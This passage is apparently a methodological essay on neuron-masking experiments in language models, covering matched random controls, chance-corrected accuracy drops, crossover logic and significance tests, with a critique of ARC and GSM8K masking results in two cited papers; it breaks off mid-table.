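A matched random mask should include only neurons that the selection left out, as the equivalent control for attention heads does in *Thought Anchors* (2025). One random draw is too few, because the spread between draws can differ from model to model and can't be known without repeating the draw. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing one matched random set of attention heads from Pythia 1B raised a score from 4.05% to 36.05%. Over eight more draws, the score averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. In OLMo 1B, all the draws fell within about one percentage point.

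The occasional extreme result has a simple explanation. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports that a few random sets happen to include neurons that the model can't do without, and that the spread keeps growing with more draws. This makes the standard deviation a poor unit for expressing how unusual a mask is. A better approach is to count how many random masks do at least as much damage as the real one:

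$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random masks at least as damaging}}{1 + \text{number of random masks}}$$

Three random masks can't give a p-value below 0.25, and 19 are necessary to reach 0.05.

The random masks also need scoring on every target task, because some benchmarks are easier to damage than others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five random attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K performance fell by 6.0% on average, compared with 2.8% on ARC Challenge and 0.2% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Even a random mask would therefore tend to reduce GSM8K performance slightly more than ARC performance.

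A random mask sometimes raises the score. In Onami and colleagues' tests, one raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on GSM8K from 62.09% to 75.28%. The intact model scored only 5.04% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, so its baseline scores may partly reflect answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. Researchers should fix any such formatting problem before masking neurons.

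### Active neurons and equal damage

A matched random mask still has an important weakness as a control, because gradient-times-activation favours strongly active neurons, whereas most randomly drawn neurons may be nearly inactive on the task. Masking the selected neurons would then remove more from the residual stream, and could hurt performance more for that reason alone.

The solution is to draw the random neurons from those about as active as the targeted ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) does something similar for individual weights. It sorts the weights in each matrix into ten bins by size and draws as many random weights from each bin as the targeted set has in that bin. For neurons, one could sort those in each layer by the average size of $a_i v_i$, the vector that a neuron adds to the stream. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) instead adds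 random features until their combined contribution is about as large as that of the tested set. This matches the amount removed but lets the number of features vary.

These controls can rule out weight size as the whole explanation. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) tests a small set of "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. Masking an equal number of neurons with unusually large weights lowered performance but didn't cause the same collapse. The keystone neurons therefore matter for more than the size of their weights, though they could still be completely general rather than task-specific.

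A control for general damage tests specificity more directly. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed the 1% of weights that seemed most important across English, Chinese and French, taking 1% from each component of each layer to spread the damage. Even so, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The model also became much worse at predicting brain activity, but a model this badly damaged would probably be worse at almost anything. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend controls that remove different weights but cause the same overall loss of language ability.

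Suppose a maths mask of 2,000 GSM8K neurons raises perplexity on ordinary text from 8 to 10. As a control, researchers could enlarge a random mask until it also raises perplexity to 10, which might take 30,000 neurons. If the maths mask then lowers GSM8K accuracy by 50 points and the random mask lowers it by 15, general damage to language can't easily explain the difference. If both masks lower accuracy by about 50 points, researchers would have little reason to call the 2,000 neurons maths neurons.

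Two masks that give equal perplexity can still damage other abilities to different degrees. Ordinary text contains few long calculations, so masking neurons for step-by-step reasoning could sharply lower scores on both GSM8K and ARC while barely changing perplexity. The perplexity control can expose a mask that breaks the model's language, but ARC is still needed to distinguish maths neurons from general reasoning neurons.

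### Masking more and more neurons

Testing only one mask size can hide a difference between two masks. Onami and colleagues found that masking the top 100 neurons had little effect and that scores declined clearly between roughly 100 and 1,000, but their main comparison in Gemma-3-12B-it masked 9,338. If two masks both reduce a score to zero, the drops are equal even if one mask needed ten times as many neurons to get there.

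The opposite problem is choosing the size that gives the most attractive result. Onami and colleagues tried the top 0.3%, 0.5% and 1%, and focused on 0.5% because task-specific neurons were clearest there. That is reasonable for exploration, but it probably makes the neurons look more specific than they would at a size fixed in advance. In Han and colleagues' test, the ratio of damage within a domain to damage outside it fell from 12.9 with the top 0.05% of neurons to 2.6 with the top 5%. Someone could therefore argue for either strong specialisation or a lot of sharing, depending on which size they reported.

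It is better to mask increasing fractions of neurons, such as 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, and plot accuracy at each step. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) does this for ARC and GSM8K in a Llama-3 8B model, with random masks for comparison. Each benchmark should have its own graph, with curves for its own mask, the other task's mask and the average of the random masks. If the neurons are specialised, the curve for the task's own mask should fall first on each graph. If the GSM8K mask's curve falls first on both, that mask is more damaging in general. Researchers can also compare the masks at equal effect by finding the size at which each one halves the score on its own task, then checking how much of the other task's score remains.

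## Reading the pattern of accuracy drops

A researcher who scores both masked models on both benchmarks has four accuracies to compare with the intact model's two. Here is an invented example:

| | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| **Intact model** | 80% | 85% |
| **GSM8K neurons masked** | 40% | 79% |
| **ARC neurons masked** | 44% | 49% |

The ARC mask costs the model 36 points on each benchmark, so it seems to harm both equally. But ARC questions have four options, and a model that knows nothing can still get about 25% by guessing. On GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number, guessing earns roughly nothing. The model therefore had 60 points to lose on ARC and 80 on GSM8K. The chance-corrected drop, the same measure as Kim and colleagues' Ability Impact Score, divides the lost accuracy by this above-chance range, so 100% means that the model does no better than guessing. In the example,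 the ARC mask removes 36/60 of the model's above-chance accuracy on ARC and 36/80 on GSM8K:

| | Drop on GSM8K | Drop on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K mask** | 50% | 10% |
| **ARC mask** | 45% | 60% |

Without the correction, a broken model can appear to have lost much more ability on one benchmark than on another. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) zeroed a random 10% of the rows in Llama-3.1-8B's weight matrices, which raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to about 40,000. Accuracy fell by 77 points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, by 58 points on ARC Easy, and by only 19 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, though the model had probably lost nearly all of its ability on all three.

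BoolQ also shows that chance isn't always one divided by the number of options. The broken model scored 63%, and some other broken versions scored 37%. Since these add up to 100%, the models were probably giving the same answer to nearly every question, some "yes" and others "no". With chance set at 50%, the chance-corrected drops are 60% and 140%, even though the models are equally useless. A benchmark whose correct answers are spread evenly over the options avoids this problem.

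The correction also magnifies noise when the intact model is barely above chance. In one of Li and Subramani's tasks, the model judges whether a logical expression is true or false. Gemma 2 2B Instruct scores 57%, seven points above chance. On 200 test questions, the standard error of a 57% score is 3.5 points, half of that margin.

### Comparing tasks and comparing masks

The GSM8K mask does five times as much damage on GSM8K as on ARC. GSM8K may be easier to disrupt than ARC, so this gap may be weaker evidence for maths neurons than it looks. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. When researchers removed whole layers one at a time from several models, removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and a coding benchmark, while summarisation stayed largely stable. They had not chosen the layers for their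 role in maths.

Chance correction doesn't solve this problem because it aligns only the top and bottom of the two scales, and one score may still fall faster than the other in between. Matched random masks give some idea of how fragile each benchmark is, but they often do too little damage to show how its score would respond to severe damage.

Li and Subramani's specificity gap avoids the problem by comparing masks on the same benchmark, for any number of tasks. If $\Delta_{A \leftarrow B}$ is the drop on task $A$ after masking task $B$'s neurons, and there are $n$ tasks, the gap for task $A$ is

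$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_{A \leftarrow A} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_{A \leftarrow B}$$

With two tasks, this is the own-task drop minus the cross-task drop on the same benchmark. Using the chance-corrected drops, the gap is 50 − 45 = 5 points for GSM8K and 60 − 10 = 50 points for ARC. (Li and Subramani use raw accuracy, which would give 4 and 30.)

The ARC mask does slightly less damage than the other mask on GSM8K. It should do more there if the 50-point gap on ARC only meant that it does more damage in general. The example is therefore a crossover, which requires both gaps to be positive.

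The crossover test doesn't depend on the chance correction. Each gap is between two scores on the same benchmark, so changing the baseline or the chance level can change the size of the gap but not its sign. The correction matters when comparing or averaging drops across benchmarks.

### Why a positive total isn't enough

Summarising the four drops in one number can be misleading. In the example, adding the own-task drops and subtracting the cross-task drops gives (50 + 60) − (10 + 45) = 55 points in favour of specialisation, even though one of the cross-task drops is 45 points.

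If the ARC mask had lowered GSM8K accuracy to 30% instead of 44%, its drop on GSM8K would be 62.5%, and the total would still be positive, at (50 + 60) − (10 + 62.5) = 37.5. But there would be no crossover, because the ARC mask would damage GSM8K more than the GSM8K mask does. The total would stay positive because it is the sum of the two gaps, which would be +50 on ARC and −12.5 on GSM8K.

A model with no specialised neurons could also produce these altered numbers. Suppose every task draws on one general resource, such as the ability to keep track of a text, and the GSM8K mask removes 40% of it while the ARC mask removes 50%. GSM8K performance declines steadily as the resource shrinks, so it drops by 50% under the GSM8K mask and 62.5% under the ARC mask. ARC performance holds up well at first and then collapses, so it drops by 10% under the GSM8K mask and 60% under the ARC mask. This pattern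 arises only because one mask is slightly more damaging and the two benchmarks respond differently to damage. One-sided results do occur in practice. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, masking ARC neurons lowered both scores, while masking GSM8K neurons barely affected ARC.

An intermediate case is even easier to misread. If the ARC mask lowered GSM8K accuracy to 36%, a 55% drop, each mask would do more damage on its own benchmark than on the other (50% against 10% for the GSM8K mask, and 60% against 55% for the ARC mask). One general resource is enough to explain this pattern, because the ARC mask is still the more damaging one on both benchmarks, though many people would call it a double dissociation. Davies describes Shallice's version of this problem, in which two patients have moderate and severe damage to the same system. The patients can show opposite patterns across two tasks if performance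 on one task declines steadily with damage, while performance on the other holds up under moderate damage but fails under severe damage. Shallice's solution was to compare the two patients on each task, which corresponds to comparing the two masks on each benchmark.

### What one general resource cannot do

The reason a crossover is stronger evidence takes only a few lines to prove. Let $r_G$ be the amount of the general resource left after the GSM8K mask, and $r_A$ the amount left after the ARC mask. Let $g(r)$ and $h(r)$ be the model's accuracy on GSM8K and ARC when an amount $r$ is left. Assume that losing some of the resource never raises either accuracy. A crossover means that

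$$g(r_G) < g(r_A) \quad \text{and} \quad h(r_A) < h(r_G)$$

The first inequality can hold only if the GSM8K mask leaves less of the resource than the ARC mask ($r_G < r_A$), and the second only if it leaves more ($r_A < r_G$). These conditions contradict each other, so no single resource of this kind can produce a crossover, whatever the shapes of the two curves.

A single resource can produce almost every other pattern. Without a crossover, one mask usually does at least as much damage as the other on both benchmarks. We can then suppose that this mask removed more of the resource and draw a curve through the observed scores for each benchmark. The exception is a reversed crossover, where each mask does more damage on the *other* task's benchmark. A single resource can't explain that either, but such a strange result would be a good reason to check whether someone had swapped the labels.

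Chater and Ganis (1991) give a plainer example of the same logic. Some patients can walk but not run, because running demands more of the same legs. Presumably no patient can run but not walk. Running and throwing are different, since a broken leg impairs running and a broken arm impairs throwing.

The argument extends to more than two tasks. If a single resource explained all the results, the mask that removed the least of it would damage its own task no more than any other mask did, so that task's specificity gap would be zero or negative. Positive gaps on *every* task therefore rule out a single resource, but a positive average doesn't. Li and Subramani's average gap for individual neurons is 29.4 points with one scoring method, but this average includes a task of completing a sentence with the right name, where masking the task's own neurons left accuracy unchanged. Researchers should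 publish the gap for each task as well as the average.

### When damage raises a score

The proof holds only if losing the resource never helps, but masking neurons sometimes does. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026), setting the selected neurons to zero tended to raise accuracy, perhaps because other groups of neurons compensated.

Suppose masking changes only the length of the model's answers. The GSM8K mask makes them too short for multi-step maths, and the ARC mask makes them so long that the model often reaches the length limit before choosing a letter. If longer answers help on GSM8K and hurt on ARC, answer length alone can produce a crossover, even if no neurons are specific to maths or science.

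Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations, and proposed a stricter pattern called a reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, define it as both scores moving in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. If losing the resource can only lower both scores, they note, the opposite movement is enough by itself. If losing it might steadily raise one score and lower the other, as with answer length, researchers need both findings.

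In the original example, the two scores move together in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. From the intact model to the GSM8K-masked model, both fall (GSM8K from 80 to 40, ARC from 85 to 79). From the GSM8K-masked model to the ARC-masked model, GSM8K accuracy rises from 40 to 44 while ARC accuracy falls from 79 to 49. A quantity that steadily helps one benchmark and hurts the other couldn't produce both results. So when a mask lowers both scores somewhat, the intact model provides the extra comparison without another experiment.

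If both benchmarks have an ideal answer length, answers that are too short or too long could lower both scores, by different amounts. Answer length alone could then produce the whole pattern of accuracy drops. To check for this, one can record the length of the answers and see whether the two masks change it in opposite directions.

A crossover rules out the most obvious alternative to specialised neurons, but it doesn't prove that there are separate modules. Chater and Ganis argue this in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, using a simple electrical system that they damaged piece by piece. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* uses a stricter index, the smaller own-task drop minus the larger cross-task drop, which would be 5 points in the original example.

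### Is the difference larger than chance?

The crossover in the example depends on the difference between 40% and 44% on GSM8K. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{1319} + \frac{0.44 \times 0.56}{1319}} \approx 0.019$$

or about 1.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 7.8 points, so the difference is only just distinguishable from zero. On ARC, the difference between 79% and 49% is far too large to be sampling error on a test of similar size. But a crossover needs both differences, so the evidence for it is only as good as the weaker one.

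Both masked models answered the same questions, and the independent calculation ignores this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the difference on each question and then finding the standard error of those differences. This gives a more precise result whenever the two models tend to find the same questions easy or hard, as two damaged copies of one model probably will. Suppose the results look like this:

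| | ARC-masked model right | ARC-masked model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K-masked model right** | 420 questions | 108 questions |
| **GSM8K-masked model wrong** | 160 questions | 631 questions |

The two models score 40% and 44%, as before. The paired standard error is about 1.2 points, and the confidence interval narrows to between 1.5 and 6.4 points.

McNemar's test does the same job for answers that are simply right or wrong. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the version

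$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of questions that only one of the models gets right. Questions on which the models agree carry no information about which mask is more damaging, so the test leaves them out. Here the statistic is (52 − 1)²/268, or 9.7, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the models had agreed no more often than by chance, about 644 questions would separate them and the statistic would be only 4.0, for exactly the same two accuracies.

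With few questions, an exact version of the test is safer. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a case with 20 problems, where one method solves 8 that the other misses and misses 1 that the other solves. The accuracy difference is 35 percentage points, but the test uses only those nine problems. If neither method were better, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

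Many models sample their answers at random, so running the same question twice can give different results. Miller calculates how much averaging several answers per question helps. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the benchmark. The analysis must use the average for each question, since counting repeated answers as separate questions would make the result look too precise.

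Related questions cause a similar problem. On MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in many languages, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.88 times the one calculated by assuming every question is independent. The same problem would arise in a test that poses each sum as an equation, a word problem and a line of Python.

These standard errors don't account for how the neurons were selected. A different sample of GSM8K questions would produce a somewhat different mask, and a five-point gap might disappear. Repeating the whole procedure with several selection samples would show how often the crossover appears. Testing many pairs of tasks also makes a false crossover more likely. Seven tasks make 21 pairs, so a researcher who tests them all needs a stricter threshold than one who named a single pair in advance.

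### Answers that cannot be scored

A multiple-choice score well below chance usually means that the model has stopped giving readable answers, as with the score of zero on PIQA in Onami and colleagues' study. On 1,000 ARC questions, guessing has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even a score of 15% is very unlikely to come from guessing.

Masking very few neurons can push accuracy below chance. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes masking three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. When asked for the capital of France, the intact model answered Paris, but the masked model produced a jumble of Chinese characters, brackets and punctuation. Such a model would score close to zero on ARC, and the chance-corrected drop would be about 140%. A value well above 100% is a useful warning, which researchers would lose by rounding it down to 100%.

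A low GSM8K score can't be read as the same warning, because chance accuracy is already zero and a model that writes sensible solutions but gets the sums wrong can score just as badly.

Partial breakdown is harder to spot. Suppose 40% of the ARC-masked model's answers in the original example are unreadable. The other 60% include all of its correct answers, so its accuracy on readable answers is 49/60, or about 82%, close to the intact model's 85%. The ARC mask might then have removed very little science knowledge and mostly damaged the model's ability to give answers in a readable form. If all the answers were readable, the drop to 49% would come entirely from wrong answers.

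Researchers should therefore report the percentages of correct, readable but wrong, and unreadable answers for every model, including the intact one. Accuracy on the readable answers is informative but not a fair replacement for overall accuracy, since the questions that produce unreadable answers may be the hardest ones.

The scoring method determines whether unreadable answers can appear in the results. Li and Subramani take the model's most likely token from its whole vocabulary, so a damaged model can answer a true/false question with neither word and score below 50%. On benchmarks like ARC, Eswar and colleagues use a program that compares only the probabilities of the listed options. It always records one of them as the answer, even when the model would write gibberish on its own. Their randomly damaged Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of about 40,000, yet it scored 24.6% on ARC Easy, as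 if it were guessing. With this kind of scoring, researchers should also let the masked model write freely and read some of the output.

Unreadable answers can't explain scores below chance when the program compares only the listed options. With this scoring, Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.2% on ARC Challenge but still 45.0% on ARC Easy after Eswar and colleagues zeroed the 10% of rows that one attribution method ranked as least important. The model must have preferred wrong options on ARC Challenge. It may have relied on simple word associations, which would often be right on easy questions but misleading on harder ones.

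### Common patterns

The table below assumes that the intact model scores well above chance and that most answers are readable. "Small" and "large" are relative to the accuracy drops from matched random masks.

| Pattern | What it supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Large own-task drops and small cross-task drops | Strong evidence that the two tasks depend on partly different neurons | Differences in answer format or length |
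| A crossover with at least one large cross-task drop | Some neurons matter more for one task, and others may serve both | Sampling error in the smaller gap; masks that push answer length in opposite directions |
| One mask harms both tasks, and the other harms only its own, without a crossover | One task may need skills that the other doesn't | One general resource, with a more damaging mask and a more fragile benchmark |
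| Each mask does most damage on its own task, but one mask is worse on both | Very little about specialisation | One general resource that the two masks damage to different degrees |
| All four drops are large and about equal | The tasks probably depend on many of the same neurons | Masks so large that both scores have hit the floor |
| Each mask does more damage on the other task | The results need more than one general resource | Swapped labels or a poor selection method |
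| Neither mask does more damage than random masks | The selection probably missed the important neurons | Masks that are too small; other neurons that compensate |
| One score is far below chance | The mask has probably broken the model's output | With scoring limited to the listed options, a preference for wrong answers |

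## The ARC and GSM8K check worked through

In *Beyond Benchmarks* (Ying and colleagues, September 2025), masking ARC neurons lowered both scores, but masking GSM8K neurons barely affected ARC. This one-sided result comes from a check on a different idea. Ying and colleagues wanted to measure what share of a model's neurons a benchmark requires. They adapted the Model Utilization Index, which *Model Utility Law* (Cao, Ying and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a few months earlier as a measure of effort. On this view, a model that reaches a given score with few neurons is more capable than one that needs many. For example, Qwen3-30B solves 90.0% of GSM8K with an index of 7.2%, while GPT-OSS-20B solves 87.9% with an index of 1.6%. Ying and colleagues take the low figure for GPT-OSS as a sign that it generalises well.

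The index is meaningful only if the model needs the neurons that the index counts, so both teams masked those neurons and measured how much performance fell on ARC and GSM8K. They designed this check to validate the count, and it does that fairly well. But Cao and colleagues also concluded that their selection rule can "separate neurons associated with distinct capabilities". This claim about specialisation needs stronger evidence.

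### One question from each benchmark

Both teams used ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions that forms the harder part of ARC. A worked example in Cao and colleagues' prompts describes a comet that passes close to a planet and makes its orbit wobble. The model must choose the most likely effect: a faster orbit, a more elliptical orbit, a change in the tilt of the planet's axis, or a higher temperature. The sample answer gives C, the change in tilt, and then explains the choice.

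In the GSM8K example from the same prompts, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes. The sample answer converts 50 minutes to 5/6 of an hour, multiplies by 12 and ends with $10.

Apart from the arithmetic, the two questions differ in where the answer comes. A model can choose C within its first few words, while the $10 depends on every step before it. (Cao and colleagues showed these examples only to base models. Models trained to follow instructions got the question alone, so they may have ordered their answers differently.)

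### How an answer becomes a mask

Both teams score neurons by projecting their outputs onto the model's vocabulary. In the notation used earlier, neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and adds $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream. Let $u_y$ be the vector that the model uses to convert the final stream into a logit for token $y$. The neuron's score for that token is

$$s_i(y) = a_i \, (v_i \cdot u_y)$$

This is the amount the neuron adds directly to the token's logit, ignoring a normalisation step that both teams leave out of the formula. A neuron with activation 2 and a dot product of 0.05 with the vector for "10" adds 0.1 to the logit of "10". In a mixture-of-experts model such as GPT-OSS, each layer has many separate feed-forward blocks, and a router picks a few of them for each token. For these models, Ying and colleagues also multiply the score by the router's weight for the neuron's block.

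The score takes little compute because it needs no gradients, but it captures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. Suppose a neuron in layer 3 detects that "$12 an hour" is a rate, and a neuron in layer 20 uses this information to promote "10". Masking either one might make the model answer incorrectly, but only the layer-20 neuron gets a high score. The score also misses neurons that help by lowering the logits of wrong answers. And a neuron that promotes digits whenever a number is expected could rank highly on GSM8K without helping to work out which number is correct.

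For each question, the researchers take the neurons with the top 0.1% of scores in each layer. (An appendix to *Beyond Benchmarks* gives 1%, but the main text and the results tables give 0.1%.) Llama-3-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so 0.1% is about 14. Every token of the model's own answer counts, even if the answer is wrong, so a neuron can qualify by strongly promoting "planet" or "therefore" once. Because the quota applies to every layer, it includes neurons from early layers, although these probably affect the answer mostly through later layers, and the score ignores such indirect effects.

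The set for a whole benchmark is the union over its questions:

$$M = \bigcup_{q} N(q)$$

Here $N(q)$ is the set of neurons selected on question $q$, and the index is the size of $M$ divided by the number of neurons in the model. A neuron selected on only one question counts as much as one selected on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

The set is a union across questions, so more varied questions make it larger. Cao and colleagues saw this effect when about 600 questions drawn from maths, coding and general tasks gave roughly the same index as 1,200 from one of these areas. ARC covers a wider range of topics than GSM8K, so its set should be larger even if no neuron in the model is specialised for science.

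The ARC set is indeed larger in all 13 models that Ying and colleagues compare, by a factor of between 1.4 and 4.3. In GPT-OSS-20B it contains 3.2% of neurons, against 1.6% for GSM8K. Changing the threshold from 0.1% to 0.08% or 0.2% leaves the ARC set about twice as large. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the sizes follow from a combined score that Cao and colleagues publish, which is accuracy divided by the square root of the index:

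$$\text{GSM8K: } \left(\frac{79.5}{39.8}\right)^2 \approx 4.0\% \qquad \text{ARC: } \left(\frac{82.1}{30.4}\right)^2 \approx 7.3\%$$

That is about 18,000 neurons for GSM8K and 33,000 for ARC.

### What the masks did

Cao and colleagues masked the top neurons in each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from a few up to 200 per layer, and compared the results with masking equal numbers of random neurons. Both the ARC mask and the GSM8K mask reduced accuracy far more than the random masks. Under the ARC mask, the two benchmarks' accuracy curves were almost identical, and both fell quickly within the first 20 neurons per layer. Under the GSM8K mask, GSM8K accuracy dropped sharply while ARC accuracy declined much more gradually.

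Ying and colleagues describe the same pattern, clearest at thresholds between 0.1% and 0.2%. In that range, the ARC mask significantly reduced both the ARC and GSM8K scores, while the GSM8K mask had "little impact" on ARC.

Both papers show the masked accuracies only as curves, so "little impact" could mean a loss of one point or of eight. In Cao and colleagues' plot, the ARC axis runs from 20% to 90% and the GSM8K axis from 0% to 90%, so curves that meet halfway down the plot represent 55% on ARC and 45% on GSM8K. The different ranges roughly correct for guessing. At that point, the model would have lost 47% of its above-chance accuracy on ARC, where chance is 25%, and 43% on GSM8K.

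The comparison with random masks may be less demanding than it looks, especially for GPT-OSS. Because GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, a random sample of all its neurons will include many in blocks that the router seldom uses for the task, and masking those should have almost no effect. Both teams say they masked the same number of random neurons as tested ones, but they don't mention matching them by layer or activity.

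It is unclear which model the main plot in *Beyond Benchmarks* shows. The text presents it as a result for GPT-OSS, but the caption names Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Cao and colleagues had already published the check on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Revisiting LLM Evaluation through Mechanism Interpretability* (2025), and the same account of the result appears in that paper's first version, from April. The caption in *Beyond Benchmarks* closely follows one in the earlier paper, so someone may have adapted it and forgotten to change the model's name. But reusing the earlier plot would have produced the same mismatch. For now, the Llama result has a clear source and the GPT-OSS result doesn't, so I would not count the two papers as independent replications.

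### The authors' explanation

Both teams attribute the asymmetry to ARC's breadth. They argue that ARC requires mathematical reasoning and other abilities, while GSM8K mainly requires mathematical reasoning. The ARC mask would then include maths neurons and lower performance on both benchmarks, while the GSM8K mask would leave intact the other abilities that ARC requires.

The union rule makes this explanation more plausible, even though losing the maths neurons should also hurt ARC if ARC requires maths. Suppose one ARC question in 20 involves a calculation. Those few questions could be enough to bring many maths neurons into the ARC mask, which would then ruin the model's GSM8K score. The GSM8K mask would lower the ARC score by at most about five points, because the other 19 questions need no calculation.

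If this version of the explanation is right, the ARC questions that the model stops answering correctly under the GSM8K mask should mostly be the ones that involve calculation. Checking this requires no further masking, but neither team reports which questions those were. New errors spread evenly over questions about comets, cells and the weather would count against the explanation.

### Could one general resource explain it?

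As Ying and colleagues describe it, the result is a single dissociation. The GSM8K mask damages GSM8K and spares ARC, but no mask damages ARC and spares GSM8K. A model without specialised neurons could produce this result if the ARC mask did more general damage and GSM8K were easier to disrupt.

Suppose both masks only make the model less reliable at each step of reasoning. The GSM8K mask leaves 90% of its reliability per step, and the larger ARC mask leaves 60%. Suppose also that an ARC question takes one step and a GSM8K problem takes eight. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's real scores, and allowing for guesses on ARC, the model's accuracy would be:

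| | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| **Intact model** | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| **GSM8K mask (invented)** | 34% | 76% |
| **ARC mask (invented)** | 1% | 59% |

The ARC mask lowers scores on both benchmarks, while the GSM8K mask lowers the GSM8K score sharply and the ARC score by only six points. Anyone who saw only these four masked scores could give the same explanation, that ARC draws on broader abilities, even though the example contains no maths neurons.

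Both assumptions are reasonable. GSM8K usually needs more steps, although the difference may be smaller for GPT-OSS, a reasoning model that can also work through an ARC question before it answers. Neither team mentions cutting the masks to the same size. If they masked the full union at each threshold, the ARC mask contained nearly twice as many neurons as the GSM8K mask in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and twice as many in GPT-OSS-20B. They might instead have ranked the neurons over the whole benchmark and taken equal numbers from each layer, but they don't describe doing so.

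However, Cao and colleagues' full curves are evidence against this general explanation. If GSM8K were more fragile, its score should fall first under both masks. In the invented example, the ARC mask removes almost all GSM8K performance while the model still scores 59% on ARC. In the real Llama results, the two scores fell together under the ARC mask, and GSM8K's fell first only under the GSM8K mask.

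This argument can be made more exact by comparing the two masks at the points where each has reduced GSM8K accuracy to 40%. If a single resource determined both scores, the masks would have removed the same amount of it at those points, so ARC accuracy should also be the same. Cao and colleagues' description suggests that ARC accuracy should instead be near 50% under the ARC mask and well above that under the GSM8K mask. The comparison needs points where GSM8K accuracy is still falling, because once it reaches zero, it can't drop further as a mask removes more of the resource.

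So the Llama curves are better evidence than the usual summary of them. They suggest the two masks damage at least partly different things, but those things are not necessarily maths and science, for two reasons.

First, both teams seem to have selected neurons on the same questions they used for scoring. They list the full test sets and mention no separate questions for selection. The ARC mask therefore probably contains the neurons that most strongly promoted the words in the model's own answers to ARC's 1,172 test questions, such as "axial" in an answer about a planet's tilt. Reusing questions inflates the score drop on the benchmark used to select the neurons. This might be why ARC scores fall as fast as GSM8K scores under the ARC mask, even though they should withstand masking better.

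The second is the score itself, which favours neurons that help output the answer over neurons that help compute it. GSM8K solutions are full of digits, and most ARC answers contain few. If the GSM8K mask mainly removed neurons for outputting digits, GSM8K accuracy would collapse and ARC accuracy would barely change. Those neurons would be specialised in a sense, but calling them neurons for mathematical reasoning would be misleading.

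Cao and colleagues repeated the masking with other scores, including raw activation and a gradient method that averages over ten steps, and on two older models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They plot these results but discuss only whether the index ranks models consistently under different scores. If the asymmetry persisted under the gradient method, which can detect indirect effects, digit-writing would be a less likely explanation.

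### The runs that would settle it

The easiest step, which needs no new runs, would be for Cao and colleagues to publish the numbers behind their curves and compare ARC accuracy at the points where each mask has halved GSM8K accuracy. A clear difference would be evidence against a single general resource, though the problem of reused questions would remain.

To remove that problem, researchers could split each benchmark in two, select neurons on one half and score the masked models on the other. They need only two masks, one of GSM8K neurons and one of ARC-only neurons, meaning those in the ARC set but not in the GSM8K set. In each layer, both masks should contain the same number of neurons. There should be enough ARC-only neurons for this, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ARC-only set contains at least 7.3 − 4.0 = 3.3% of all neurons when the full test sets are used.

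Using the whole ARC set would make the result harder to interpret. If ARC does require maths, the full ARC mask includes maths neurons and might damage GSM8K as badly as the GSM8K mask does. Finding no crossover would then fit both explanations. With the ARC-only mask, the authors' explanation implies a crossover, because ARC accuracy should fall while most GSM8K accuracy remains, whereas a single general resource can't produce one.

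Scoring two masked models on two benchmarks takes four runs. If the ARC-only mask damages both benchmarks more than the GSM8K mask does, the paper's explanation is in serious doubt. The ARC-only mask might also have very little effect on either benchmark, perhaps because removing the shared neurons from the mask has made it too weak. The researchers would then have to repeat the test with larger masks before drawing a conclusion.

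A fifth run could check whether the GSM8K neurons merely write digits, by asking for a number already in the story, such as how much Weng earns per hour. A model that has lost only its ability to calculate should still answer $12.

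## What studies with many tasks found

The ARC mask lowered scores on both ARC and GSM8K, perhaps because ARC draws on broad abilities, or perhaps because that mask would lower any score. Testing the same masked model on translation, grammar and law would help to tell these explanations apart, since a generally harmful mask should lower scores on all of them.

Extending the four cells to more tasks gives a source-by-target matrix, with a row for each mask and a column for each benchmark. With $n$ tasks it has $n$ own-task drops along the diagonal and $n(n-1)$ cross-task drops everywhere else. Here is an invented example with four tasks, using chance-corrected drops:

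| | Sums in digits | Sums in words | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Digits mask** | 60% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| **Words mask** | 50% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| **ARC Easy mask** | 10% | 10% | 60% | 50% |
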